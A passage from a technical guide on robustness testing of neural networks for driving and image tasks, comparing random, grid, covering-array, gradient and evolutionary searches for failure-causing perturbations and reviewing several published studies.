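*d* = −*σ* Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*μ*),

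where *σ* is the strength of the random noise, *μ* the error rate in that noise, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With *σ* = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is only 0.23 away. The random noise itself typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by 5.54, or 24 times as far. Neural networks have curved boundaries, but those that Ford and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet followed the formula closely. A tiny adversarial change can therefore belong to a large region of errors that ordinary noise also reaches.

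The same formula shows why the size of the smallest harmful change is a poor guide to risk. If the error rate fell from 1% to one in a million, the distance to the nearest error would grow only from 0.23 to 0.48. The model would fail 10,000 times less often in random noise, yet a search would still find an error very close to the original image. Measuring the error rate in realistic noise estimates more directly how often the model will fail.

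In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) propose searching for adversarial examples that are relatively likely to occur in use, since testers may otherwise waste their budget on unrealistic or extremely rare failures. This is sensible, but it requires a good estimate of which images the system will receive.

A tester can also check how much a failure depends on the exact pattern. For the noisy circles, the tester can keep their positions, draw new random noise 100 times and repeat the test, then replace the noise with grey or blurred spots that look more like dirt. If most versions still send the robot off the track, the network depends too heavily on a few small areas, and real dirt could cause the same failure. If only the original pattern sends it off the track, the failure matters mainly for security. Security can still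 be important on public roads, where Doan and colleagues suggest someone might put stickers on roadside objects to disturb the detection of a vehicle ahead.

### When gradient methods are the better choice

A tester with full (white-box) access to the network can compute the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the output. One backward pass computes the gradient for all 960,000 values of the example image in about the time of a few ordinary predictions. Estimating the gradient by changing one value at a time would take 960,000 predictions, and a full EvoAttack run can use up to 32,000. Gradient methods are therefore usually better for finding small changes spread over many pixels. A gradient method's failure to find a small harmful change is also stronger evidence of robustness than a failed genetic search.

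A tester with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs, so they can only approximate its gradient. *On the Strengths of Pure Evolutionary Algorithms in Generating Adversarial Examples* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2023) compared evolutionary search with a method that approximates the gradient. On five image classifiers, the evolutionary methods always found an adversarial example within the budget, while the other method sometimes failed. This doesn't show that evolutionary search would beat a method that uses the true gradient.

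Evolutionary search can compete even with white-box methods when the aim is to change as few pixels as possible. The number of changed pixels is always a whole number, so it has no useful gradient. In *Black Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi Objective Optimisation* (2023), a population-based search had a higher success rate than leading white-box methods and changed fewer pixels.

Gradients are also of limited use when the score comes from a complete driving system, because most simulators and braking rules don't provide them. They also help little with discrete choices, such as which effects to combine or how many noisy circles to use. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends evolutionary search for such choices, for black-box models and for tests with several objectives. It also describes combining evolutionary search with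 gradients, using a population to keep the candidates varied and gradients to improve each one. In the robot test, for example, the evolutionary search could choose the number and positions of the circles, and a gradient method could then set the noise inside them.

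## Comparing the search with random, grid and combinatorial testing

A genetic algorithm takes effort to set up, so a tester needs to know what it offers over simpler methods. Grid search runs every combination of a fixed set of levels, so it finds every failure at those levels but can miss one that occurs only between them. Random search gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. If 20 of 1,000 random configurations make the car hit the pedestrian, the true rate is probably between 1.2% and 3.1%. Combinatorial testing uses a covering array, a list of tests that includes every combination of levels for any two effects.

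A guided search oversamples failures. If 400 of its 1,000 candidates cause a crash, the 40% reflects how well the algorithm concentrated on dangerous configurations, so it cannot be used to estimate how often the car would crash.

Even the estimate from random testing applies only to the distribution the tester draws from. If all levels are equally likely, dense smoke on a soaked lens counts as much as a light haze, although the haze is far more common on real roads.

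### How many random tests are enough

Suppose a share *p* of all configurations causes a failure. One random test misses these configurations with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* independent tests all miss them with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If each test has a probability *p* = 0.01 of finding a failure, the chance that *N* = 299 independent tests all miss is 0.99<sup>299</sup>, or 4.95%, so the chance of at least one hit is just over 95%. For other failure rates, the tester can find the *N* needed for a 95% chance by dividing ln 0.05 by ln(1 − *p*) and rounding up.

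| Share of configurations that fail | Random tests for a 95% chance of a hit | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2.1 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 20.8 days |

The number of random tests needed to find a failure with a given probability depends on the fraction of configurations that fail, not on the number of effects. Fifteen effects at six levels give about 470 billion configurations, but if 1% of them cause a crash, 299 random tests have a 95% chance of finding one. A large search space therefore justifies a genetic algorithm only if failures are also rare.

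If 299 random tests produce no failures, the same formula gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. A genetic algorithm that finds no failures does not give this confidence, because each generation depends on the previous one.

A few hundred random tests are a sensible start for most projects. If they produce many crashes, a guided search can find more, but random testing already finds them easily. A guided search becomes more attractive when random tests produce no crashes, provided the fitness score improves as configurations get closer to one.

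### Single effects, pairs and the full grid

The table compares systematic test sets for four effects at six levels each, including level 0.

| Test set | Number of tests | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| One effect at a time | 1 + 4 × 5 = 21 | Every level of every effect alone |
| Covering array for pairs | At least 6 × 6 = 36 | Every pair of levels, usually with other effects active |
| All mixtures of up to two effects | 21 + 6 × 25 = 171 | Every pair of levels with nothing else active |
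| Covering array for triples | At least 6<sup>3</sup> = 216 | Every combination of levels of any three effects |
| Full grid | 6<sup>4</sup> = 1,296 | Every combination |

A covering array for pairs needs at least 36 tests because two effects have 36 pairs of levels, and each test covers only one of them. The smallest possible array here has 37 tests. An array of 36 would solve Euler's thirty-six officers puzzle, which Gaston Tarry proved unsolvable around 1900.

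*A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues, 2021) gives a smaller example, with four parameters that have three values each. A full grid has 81 tests, but nine are enough to cover every pair of values from any two parameters. One such array, shown here, uses 0 for absent, 1 for light and 2 for heavy.

| Test | Smoke | Blur | Darkness | Lens water |
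|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Any two columns contain each of the nine pairs exactly once. But every test except the first has three active effects. Light smoke and light lens water occur together only in test 4, which also darkens the image. If the car crashes in that test, the tester must run more tests to tell which effects were responsible.

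Many images from a covering array may also be unreadable, because with six levels each test has on average about 3.3 of the four effects active, often at high levels. The 171 tests with at most two active effects avoid most of this problem, but they take almost five times as long to run as the 37 in the covering array.

A covering array is better than random testing at finding a failure that needs one exact pair of levels, such as smoke at 5 with lens water at 5. The pair occurs in one of 36 random configurations, so random testing needs 107 tests for a 95% chance of including it, while the array is certain to include it in 37. Covering arrays also grow slowly as the tester adds effects, so they remain practical with 15 effects. NIST, the US standards institute, suggests that coverage of the input space may be the only way to judge whether tests of an autonomous system are adequate, since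 measures based on program structure don't apply to many AI components.

Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues applied the method to three networks that predict a steering angle from camera images. They used seven image changes, including blur, brightness and rotation, with ten settings each. For each of 19 photographs, they first tested each of the 70 settings on its own and kept only those that changed every network's predicted angle by at most 2.5°. This left between 16 and 50 settings. They then built a covering array from these, usually with about 121 tests per photograph.

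For one photograph, 29 of the 121 mixtures changed the Autumn network's predicted steering angle by more than 2.5°, and 95 changed the Chauffeur network's by that much. The third network, Rambo, had no such failures on eight of the 19 photographs. Each change in a mixture was harmless alone, so these failures came from combining them. Some may only be sums of small errors, because three changes that each turn the steering by 2° can turn it by 6° together. Rotation and sideways shifts can also change the correct steering angle, so a different prediction isn't always wrong.

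The experiment had no random baseline, so it doesn't show whether 121 random mixtures of the same harmless settings would have done as well. A follow-up by Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2021), *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared the mixtures with the DeepTest tool at equal numbers of tests. The mixtures activated more neurons in most cases, but neuron coverage is a poor indicator of failures, and the researchers left the comparison with random testing to future work. *CIT4DNN* applies combinatorial testing to an image generator's internal variables instead of named effects, so it can produce unusual images that no filter would create.

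### Testing NSGA-II against a complete grid

Testers rarely know how many failures a search has missed. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, August 2026) solved this by using a search space small enough to test completely. It uses NSGA-II to look for perturbations that badly damage the model's performance while leaving the image close to the original. The image tests used four effects, speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation, at six levels each.

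The researchers tested CaiT-S36, an image classifier that correctly classified 86.7% of 10,000 small photographs from the Tiny-ImageNet dataset. For each of the 1,296 configurations, they perturbed all 10,000 photographs and recorded the loss of accuracy and the fidelity. They measured fidelity with both SSIM and KID, reversing the KID scale so that higher values meant greater fidelity. The complete results gave the true Pareto front, which had 27 members under each measure.

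They then ran each search ten times and tracked its recall, the share of the true front that it had found after each new configuration. A search's score is the area under its recall curve. A score close to 1 means the search found the whole front almost immediately.

Random search should score about 0.5 whatever the size of the front. It tests configurations in random order, so after testing any fraction of them it has found, on average, the same fraction of the front. The average curve is therefore a straight line from 0 to 1, and the area below it is one half. For any search, the number of configurations tested before reaching an average member of the front is roughly (1 − score) × 1,296.

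| Method | Score with SSIM | Tests to reach an average member | Score with KID | Tests to reach an average member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II (TESTNAV) | 0.704 | 384 | 0.686 | 407 |
| Greedy search | 0.557 | 574 | 0.464 | 695 |
| Scalar genetic algorithm | 0.540 | 596 | 0.552 | 581 |
| Random search | 0.510 | 635 | 0.503 | 644 |

At each step, the greedy search compares neighbours that differ by one level in one effect. It moves to the best neighbour, or restarts if none is better than the current point. The greedy search and the scalar genetic algorithm both maximise the smaller of damage and fidelity. On images, NSGA-II was clearly the best of the four methods, and it reached an average member of the front about 1.6 times as fast as random search.

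However, measuring success by recall favours NSGA-II, because recall counts every member of the front equally, including the almost harmless images at one end and the almost unreadable ones at the other. The minimum score rewards only configurations in between, so it does not steer the two scalar methods towards the ends. A tester who wants a few readable, damaging images may not need the complete front, and the study did not measure how quickly each method found such images.

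Arif and colleagues ran the same comparison on language and programming tasks, perturbing the text with changes such as typos and extra spaces. One task was to recognise questions with the same meaning, and the other two, HumanEval and MBPP, were to write short programs. The fidelity measures were chrF, which compares sequences of characters, and BERT-F1, which uses a language model to compare meaning.

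| Task and fidelity measure | Members of the front | NSGA-II | Best scalar method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question pairs, chrF | 13 | 0.646 | 0.693 (genetic) |
| Question pairs, BERT-F1 | 12 | 0.651 | 0.782 (greedy) |
| HumanEval, chrF | 20 | 0.729 | 0.753 (genetic) |
| HumanEval, BERT-F1 | 17 | 0.730 | 0.783 (greedy) |
| MBPP, chrF | 24 | 0.697 | 0.681 (greedy) |
| MBPP, BERT-F1 | 30 | 0.690 | 0.751 (greedy) |

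A scalar method won in five of these six cases. Arif and colleagues conclude that NSGA-II helps when the front is broad. The number of members alone can't explain the results, because greedy search won on the largest front, which had 30 members.

### Which parts of the search helped

The researchers also ran the search with only one objective at a time. Across all tasks, maximising damage alone scored between 0.185 and 0.384, far worse than random search. This is consistent with the earlier argument that scoring images only on damage drives a search towards ruined ones.

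Maximising fidelity alone did surprisingly well, scoring from 0.612 to 0.771. On images, even the lowest score would beat the greedy search and the scalar genetic algorithm. The highest is above NSGA-II's best score on any task, so fidelity alone must have beaten the full method at least once. Much of the front consists of mild perturbations, which a search for high fidelity tests first. Arif and colleagues conclude that both objectives are necessary, but these figures support that only weakly.

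Seven proxies for danger, including neuron coverage, surprise and the model's uncertainty, were less useful than the two objectives together. After using the whole budget, NSGA-II had found 99.3% of the SSIM front on average. The best proxy, a finer version of neuron coverage, had found 90.0%, and the worst had found 49.6%. With KID, the best proxy also reached 99.3%. However, the budget was large enough to test most of the space, so a high final recall doesn't show that a search was fast.

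The make-up of the image fronts supports testing combinations.

| Active effects | Configurations | Front members, SSIM | Front members, KID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 150 | 12 | 7 |
| 3 | 500 | 4 | 14 |
| 4 | 625 | 2 | 2 |

Under SSIM, 18 of the 27 front members combine effects, and under KID 23 of 27 do, so one-at-a-time testing would miss most of either front. One-at-a-time testing is still efficient for its size, because its 20 perturbed configurations include nine members of the SSIM front, while a random first population of 110, the size TESTNAV uses, includes 2.3 on average.

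The same counts suggest a simple method that the study did not include. A tester could run the clean image first, then all single effects, all pairs, all triples and all mixtures of four, in random order within each group. Under SSIM, the members of the front would come after 182 tests on average, which gives an expected score of 0.860, well above NSGA-II's 0.704. Under KID, the expected score is 0.755, also well above NSGA-II's 0.686. On the language and programming tasks, this order would beat every tested method in four of the six cases.

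Arif and colleagues' published counts suggest that fixed orders can be effective, at least for four effects, although they reject such orders because fidelity doesn't fall steadily as effects are added. The simple order would still need about 1,090 tests on average to find the last member of the front under SSIM. It also becomes impractical with many effects, since 15 effects have 56,875 mixtures of three. A good compromise is to test the single effects and some pairs first, then put the best of them into the genetic algorithm's first population.

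### The claim of recovery up to 2.15 times faster

Arif and colleagues report that TESTNAV recovers the complete front up to 2.15 times faster than the baselines that also recover it, but this figure is for the most favourable case. Full recovery required testing 35.8% to 89.3% of the space, or 464 to 1,157 of the 1,296 configurations. Random search needs 92% to 97% of the space on average to find every member of a front of this size, so the slowest case saved very little. On images, final recall was 99.3% over ten runs, which means the search missed about two members in total.

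NSGA-II's reported performance may be inflated because its settings were chosen on the same tasks used to evaluate it. The researchers tried 64 combinations of population size, crossover and mutation settings on all eight pairs of task and fidelity measure, with ten repeats, or 5,120 runs in total. They then reported results for the combination that recovered the fronts best. The scalar genetic algorithm used the same settings, although they had been selected for NSGA-II.

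This tuning took little compute because the researchers had already evaluated every configuration and could look up the results. A tester with a new model would need to run 1,296 tests to build such a table, and would then have no need to search. Tuning the search on some models and effects and measuring its speed on others would give a fairer estimate.

The study is still the clearest evidence that a Pareto search can find damaging, faithful image perturbations sooner than random search. The gain was moderate in a small search space and might be larger with more effects, where random search rarely reaches the mild mixtures. The study measured damage as lost classification accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the search would find hazards equally well.

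### Random and optimised perturbations on driving detectors

In *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared random and guided search on driving detectors that combine images from several cameras around the car to place objects on a map seen from above. They changed either the colour, the scale and position, or the motion blur of each camera's image separately. With the six cameras of the nuScenes dataset, each search had 12 to 24 numbers to choose.

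SimpleDIRECT is a deterministic search, not a genetic algorithm. It divides the space of settings into boxes, tests the centre of each and splits the most promising boxes into thirds. It judges boxes by their score, their size and how steeply the score changes nearby. The score is the distance between true objects and their matching detections, set to a maximum value for objects with no match. A count of lost objects would give the search no guidance until another object disappeared.

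The table shows how many objects two versions of the PETR detector still found, averaged over five frames, where a frame is the set of images that all the cameras take at one moment. Lower numbers mean a more successful search. Random search, SimpleDIRECT and Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to earlier results, each had 2,000 attempts. The fixed perturbations used the maximum strength in one direction or the other, and the table gives the more damaging of the two.

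| Detector and effect | Clean | Fixed maximum | Random | SimpleDIRECT | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, colour | 38.4 | 23.4 | 24.4 | 23.2 | 19.8 |
| ResNet50, scale and position | 38.4 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 14.4 | 15.6 |
| ResNet50, motion blur | 38.4 | 36.0 | 23.6 | 21.4 | 23.2 |
| VoVNet, colour | 36.4 | 27.2 | 27.6 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| VoVNet, scale and position | 36.4 | 13.4 | 10.8 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
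| VoVNet, motion blur | 36.4 | 30.4 | 9.8 | 7.0 | 9.6 |

SimpleDIRECT made the detectors lose between 9% and 28% more objects than random search did. The gain is consistent but modest, and it comes from only five frames, which were also used to choose one setting of SimpleDIRECT. For colour, even the fixed maximum did slightly more damage than the best of 2,000 random attempts. The worst colours probably lie near the limits of several settings at once, where random draws in 18 dimensions seldom fall. Any baseline should therefore include the extreme settings.

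A second experiment, on the full validation set of 150 scenes and 6,019 frames, found a much larger gap between SimpleDIRECT and random search, but SimpleDIRECT may have had many more attempts. The detector, a small BEVFormer model that used only the current images, had an average precision of 0.132 on clean images. Random colour changes lowered it to 0.122, and optimised ones lowered it to 0.007. Random search had five attempts per frame, about 30,000 in all. SimpleDIRECT optimised two frames in each scene, 300 in total, and reused each result on the frames that followed in the same scene. If it used the 2,500 attempts per frame allowed in the paper's main benchmark, it had 750,000 in all.

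The experiment therefore does not compare the search methods fairly, but it does show that a perturbation found on one frame can disturb many later frames of the same scene. The detector was much more resistant when it also used earlier images, with a precision of 0.370 on clean images and 0.267 under the optimised colours. However, the search had not taken the detector's use of earlier images into account.

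Guided search can also change which model looks safest. In the benchmark of ten models, BEVDet's precision fell from 0.300 to zero under all three kinds of perturbation, though an earlier study had found it fairly resistant to random damage. PolarFormer held up best. A drop to zero under every perturbation is reason to check the test setup for a fault, but if the result is real, random testing had badly overestimated BEVDet's robustness.

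### More failures can mean fewer kinds of failure

A search that finds more failures does not necessarily find more kinds of failure. *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* (Klück, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares a genetic algorithm, random testing and covering arrays on two emergency braking systems. The tests varied the traffic scene, such as the speeds and positions of cars and pedestrians, rather than the image. The study sorted crashes into five types by which road user the car hit and, for pedestrians, whether it hit them from the front or the side.

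The genetic and random figures below are averages over ten repeats. The crash types are those that appeared in any repeat.

| Method | Tests | Crashes, system 1 | Crashes, system 2 | Crash types, system 1 | Crash types, system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | About 970 | 198 | 397 | 5 | 4 |
| Random | 978 | 39 | 34 | 5 | 4 |
| Covering array for pairs | 978 | 36 | 77 | 4 | 5 |
| Covering array for triples | 21,418 | 1,851 | 1,898 | 5 | 5 |

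The genetic algorithm found 5 times as many crashes as random testing on the first system and almost 12 times as many on the second. But in more than 9,000 tests of the second system, over ten repeats, it never found a frontal collision with a pedestrian crossing from the left. The covering array for pairs found one in a set of 978 tests. Klück and colleagues suggest that the genetic algorithm concentrated on crashes that were easier to find, such as those with the pedestrian crossing from the right on the first system.

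Only the array for triples found all five types on both systems, but it had about 22 times as many tests as each of the others. The random baseline is also questionable. The array for triples produced the missing crash in 1.3% of its tests. At that rate, 9,780 random tests would almost certainly have found it, but they never did. The random tests must have contained a very different mix of scenes, perhaps because of how the researchers removed impossible combinations.

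Pareto searches have a more basic problem with coverage. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) argue in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* that a Pareto front is usually too thin to represent all failures. With two objectives, the dangerous results typically fill an area, while the front is a line along its edge, so a search that converges on the front leaves most of the area unexplored.

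They measured coverage as the average distance from each of many known failures to the nearest failure that the search found. For example, suppose failures occur at every setting from 0 to 10. A search that finds a hundred failures between 4 and 5 has an average distance of 2.05. A search that finds only three, at 1, 5 and 9, covers the range better, with an average distance of 0.9.

One of the two test systems was an automated parking system from industry, tested in a scene where a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle. The search could change the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and when the pedestrian starts to walk. To map the failures, the researchers ran a grid of 15,625 simulations, which took about 43 hours and produced 558 failures. Each search then had 2,000 simulations and ten repeats. The table gives the average distance for three definitions of failure, from loose to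 strict.

| Share of the grid that fails | NSGA-II | NSGA-II with added diversity | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.073 |
| 0.6% | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.171 |
| 0.4% | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.272 |

Random search covered the failures best in every row, and its lead over NSGA-II was statistically significant in all but the last. In one run with the loosest definition, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random search only 89, but the 89 were spread much more widely. Adding a novelty objective and a supply of new random candidates improved NSGA-II, but not enough to overtake random search. The results were similar on the second system, a classifier of handwritten digits.

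This evidence is strong for small search spaces. With three settings, 2,000 random tests can cover the space fairly densely, which they could not do with 15 effects. Random search's lead also shrank as failures became rarer, which is when a genetic algorithm is most useful. The theoretical argument explains only part of the result, because the researchers counted every failure found during the search, not just those on the final front.

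The results of Sorokin and colleagues and of Arif and colleagues are compatible because they measured different things. NSGA-II can be better at finding the best trade-offs between damage and fidelity but worse at covering all the ways a system fails. A tester who wants to repair a model needs to find many different causes of failure, so the result on coverage matters more.

### A fair comparison

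Many published comparisons are hard to interpret because the baseline is either unclear, as with SiMOOD's tenfold speedup, or disadvantaged, as random search was in the MLCSHE experiment. A tester can avoid most of these problems by setting the rules of the comparison before the first run.

All methods should search the same space, with the same effects, levels, scenes and limits on fidelity. If the genetic algorithm starts with one to three active effects, random search should draw its configurations in the same way. Otherwise most random images will be unreadable, and the genetic algorithm will do better because of its starting population. The baselines should include single effects and extreme settings.

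A fair comparison gives each method the same number of simulations, including those used for tuning. If there is time for 2,000 simulations and the tester uses 500 to choose the genetic algorithm's mutation rate, the algorithm has 1,500 left, while random search gets all 2,000. Alternatively, the tester can tune the algorithm on a different model or scene and keep those settings.

The tester also has to decide whether to limit the search by number of tests or by time. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with the ResNet50 detector, 2,000 attempts took 8.2 minutes with random search and 55.1 minutes with Bayesian optimisation. Random search could have made more than 13,000 attempts in 55.1 minutes. Efficient software can matter as much as the choice of method. In *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Sui (2026) processed many inputs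 at once, which let them test up to 40 times as many inputs per second and find up to four times as many failures in the same time. When each test is a one-minute simulation, the time taken to choose the next one hardly matters, and counting tests is enough.

Every search depends on its random seed. In the braking experiments, the number of crashes the genetic algorithm found on the second system ranged from 109 to 661 across repeats, so a single run could have suggested almost any advantage over random testing. Ten repeats per method are a reasonable minimum, and 20 or 30 are better if the tests take little compute.

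**Distinct failures.** The tester should define in advance when two failures count as the same, for example when the same effects are active and the detector misses the same object. A failure should count only if it recurs in a rerun. *DreamTest* (2026), which concerns agents trained by trial and error, provides a good model. In its comparison, each method proposes 50 tests, and a failure counts only if it is confirmed and differs from those already known. Random testing found fewer than one new failure on average in two of the three environments, and no search algorithm was best in all three.

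The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, also called the Mann–Whitney test, checks whether one method's results tend to rank above the other's, without assuming that the results follow a bell curve. With three runs per method, the *p*-value is at least 0.1, above the usual limit of 0.05, even if every result from one method ranks above every result from the other. With five runs per method, the smallest possible *p*-value is 0.008.

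A *p*-value does not show how large the difference is. The Vargha–Delaney effect size does this by comparing every run of method *X* with every run of method *Y*:

*A*<sub>12</sub> = (number of pairs that *X* wins + half the number of ties) / (number of pairs).

Suppose three genetic searches find 5, 7 and 9 distinct failures and three random searches find 4, 6 and 7. If each genetic search is compared with each random search, the genetic search finds more failures in six of the nine pairs and the same number in one. Counting the tie as half gives an effect size of 6.5 / 9 = 0.72, where 0.5 would mean no difference. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) reports both kinds of statistic for a search that reached failure rates up to five times those of random testing.

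Plotting the number of distinct failures against the number of tests run also helps, because one method may be ahead after 200 tests and behind after 2,000. The better choice then depends on how many tests the tester can run.

### Which method to use

The methods work well together, and a tester can often switch to methods lower in this table as a project progresses. The figures assume about one minute per test.

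| Situation | Method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| First test of a new model | Every effect alone, then pairs | Misses failures that need three or more effects |
| Up to four effects at six levels, one scene | Full grid | Can miss failures between the levels |
| The tester needs a failure rate | Random sampling, weighted by how common each condition is | Needs about 300 tests without a failure to support a rate below 1% |
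| The tester must show which combinations were covered | Covering array, using levels that are harmless alone | Several active effects make causes hard to identify |
| Crashes are common in the first 300 random tests | More random tests, sorted by type of failure | Finds few examples of the rarest types |
| Crashes are rare and a graded score is available | Genetic algorithm, with random search as a baseline | Produces many copies of the same failure |
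| The tester wants the mildest dangerous perturbations | NSGA-II with danger and fidelity as objectives | The front does not cover all failures |
| A few continuous settings, such as blur angle and brightness | SimpleDIRECT or Bayesian optimisation | Bayesian optimisation becomes slow with many settings |
| The tester wants as many different causes as possible | Random tests or a covering array, then a guided search from each new failure | Needs a clear rule for when two failures are different |

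## Turning the failures found into causes, fixes and safety evidence

A search returns configurations that made the car crash, but many of them contain effects that had nothing to do with the crash. Selection acts on whole configurations, so a harmless effect survives if it appears with a dangerous one. The tester has to find out which effects contributed to the crash before repairing anything.

### Reducing a failure to its smallest form

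The tester first replays the failure with the same scene and random seed, then removes perturbations one at a time, restoring any whose removal prevents the crash. The tester then lowers the levels of the remaining perturbations step by step until any further reduction would let the car stop in time.

The most dangerous configuration in the earlier hand-worked generation combined smoke at 3, darkness at 2 and lens water at 4. The car needs 10.33 m to stop.

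| Run | Smoke | Darkness | Lens water | First detection (invented) | Does the car stop in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9.0 m | No |
| Without smoke | 0 | 2 | 4 | 16.0 m | Yes |
| Without lens water | 3 | 2 | 0 | 18.0 m | Yes |
| Without darkness | 3 | 0 | 4 | 9.5 m | No |
| Less smoke | 2 | 0 | 4 | 10.0 m | No |
| Even less smoke | 1 | 0 | 4 | 12.5 m | Yes |
| Less lens water | 2 | 0 | 3 | 11.0 m | Yes |

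The crash doesn't need darkness. Smoke at 2 with lens water at 4 is one smallest form of it, but there may be others. A tester who lowered the lens water first might find that smoke at 3 with lens water at 3 also causes a crash. With only two effects left, testing all 36 mixtures takes 36 minutes at one minute per run. This is worth doing because it shows the whole boundary between safe and unsafe mixtures, and whether either effect causes a crash alone.

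Some effects can replace each other. If either blur or darkness is enough to cause a crash, removing one of them changes nothing, but removing both prevents the crash. The tester should therefore remove one effect and repeat the checks on the remaining effects. When ten or more effects are active, removing half of them at a time, which software testers call delta debugging, saves runs.

A single run can also mislead the tester. If a reduced configuration causes a crash in half of its runs, one safe run could make the removed effect look necessary. The chance that five runs all end safely is only about 3%. The tester should also check that the detector still misses the same pedestrian, because a reduced configuration can cause a different failure.

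### Grouping failures and describing them

Reduction makes failures easier to group. Forty crashes that looked different may all reduce to smoke combined with lens water, so the tester can treat them as one problem. A rule-learning program can also describe the dangerous region directly from the levels and outcomes that the search recorded, for example "smoke at 2 or more and lens water at 4 or more".

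Such rules can be wrong if the search tested few safe configurations. If almost every recorded configuration with smoke also contained heavy lens water, the program may produce a rule that smoke alone is dangerous. The program needs safe examples that closely resemble the unsafe ones.

*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events…* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) presents SEDE, a method that uses genetic searches to produce both kinds of example. It deals with a harder case, where the failures are real photographs and nobody has recorded the conditions that caused them. The researchers tested it on three driver-monitoring networks, two that recognised the direction of the head and one that located points on the face.

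For each photograph that the network got wrong, SEDE calculates a heatmap of how much each neuron in a layer contributed to the output. It then groups photographs with similar heatmaps, which produced 31 groups across the three networks. For each group, SEDE runs three searches over the settings of a face simulator, such as head angle and lamp position.

1. The first search looks for varied simulated images that belong to the group, whether or not the network fails on them. Let *d* be the distance between an image's heatmap and that of the group's most central photograph, divided by the group's radius. The search minimises *d* while it is above 1, which means that the image is outside the group. Once the image is inside, the search minimises its similarity to the nearest other candidate. Similarity never exceeds 1, so an image inside the group always scores better than one outside.
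2. The second search looks for an image close to each of these on which the network fails. Where the network is still right, the search favours images that make it less certain.
3. The third search starts from the unsafe images and looks for the closest image to each that the network handles correctly.

Each search used 25 candidates and 100 generations. The three searches together took about 80 hours per group with a simple simulator and 400 hours with a more detailed one.

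A program called PART then learns rules that separate the unsafe images from the safe ones. In one example, the network fails if the head is turned by more than 50.34°, or if it is turned by more than 30° and tilted by more than 60°. PART leaves out any condition that the safe and unsafe images share, such as a head that always looks up, so SEDE adds the range of that setting to the rule.

The first search produced images for 27 of the 31 groups, compared with 23 for ordinary NSGA-II. SEDE found no unsafe images for one of the 27, possibly because those failures involved jewellery, which the simulator could not draw. For each of the other 26 groups, Fahmy and colleagues used the rules to generate 500 new images. In 25 groups, the network was significantly less accurate on these images than on random ones. They also retrained each network with 50 rule-based images per group, and compared the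 results with adding random simulated images and with HUDD, which added only the random simulated images that most resembled the failure groups.

| | Head direction, simple simulator | Head direction, detailed simulator | Points on the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random simulated images | 87.0% | 85.2% | 43.2% |
| Accuracy on images that match a rule | 6.2–79.8% | 34.0–66.6% | 2.0–39.2% |
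| Accuracy on real photographs, original network | 51.7% | 51.0% | 80.1% |
| After retraining with random images | 44.3% | 55.6% | 77.4% |
| After retraining with HUDD | 45.8% | 60.7% | 79.9% |
| After retraining with SEDE | 56.2% | 69.7% | 86.1% |

Some of the rules describe conditions in which the network almost always fails, but the weakest rule describes conditions in which the network is still right 79.8% of the time.

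The retraining gains are probably overstated, because the photographs used to measure them also supplied the failures that SEDE started from. HUDD had the same advantage, so SEDE's lead of 6 to 10 percentage points over HUDD is a fairer measure of what the searches and rules added. The researchers also used these photographs to choose the best of three retrained networks. For the two head-direction networks, all the photographs showed the same person.

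A perturbation tester can skip the most computationally demanding part of SEDE because the perturbation levels that caused each failure are already known. Pairing each failure with a close safe case is still useful, and reduction supplies these pairs without extra work. In the example, smoke at level 2 with lens water at level 4 causes a crash, but lowering either by one level prevents it.

### Training on the worst variants

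Searching during training can prevent some failures. *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Saha and colleagues, 2020) presents SENSEI, which keeps a small population of altered versions of each training image. In each pass through the training data, SENSEI recombines and mutates the alterations, then trains the model on the version of each image with the highest loss, the error measure that training tries to reduce. Because the model changes after every pass, the search keeps adapting to the model's current weaknesses.

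Gao and colleagues tested SENSEI on 15 image classifiers, using rotation, shifting, shear, zoom, brightness and contrast. They measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly in every altered version tested. The table gives averages, and those for six kinds of change exclude two face-recognition networks.

| Training method | Robust accuracy, three kinds of change | Robust accuracy, six kinds of change |
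|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 4.8% | 0.5% |
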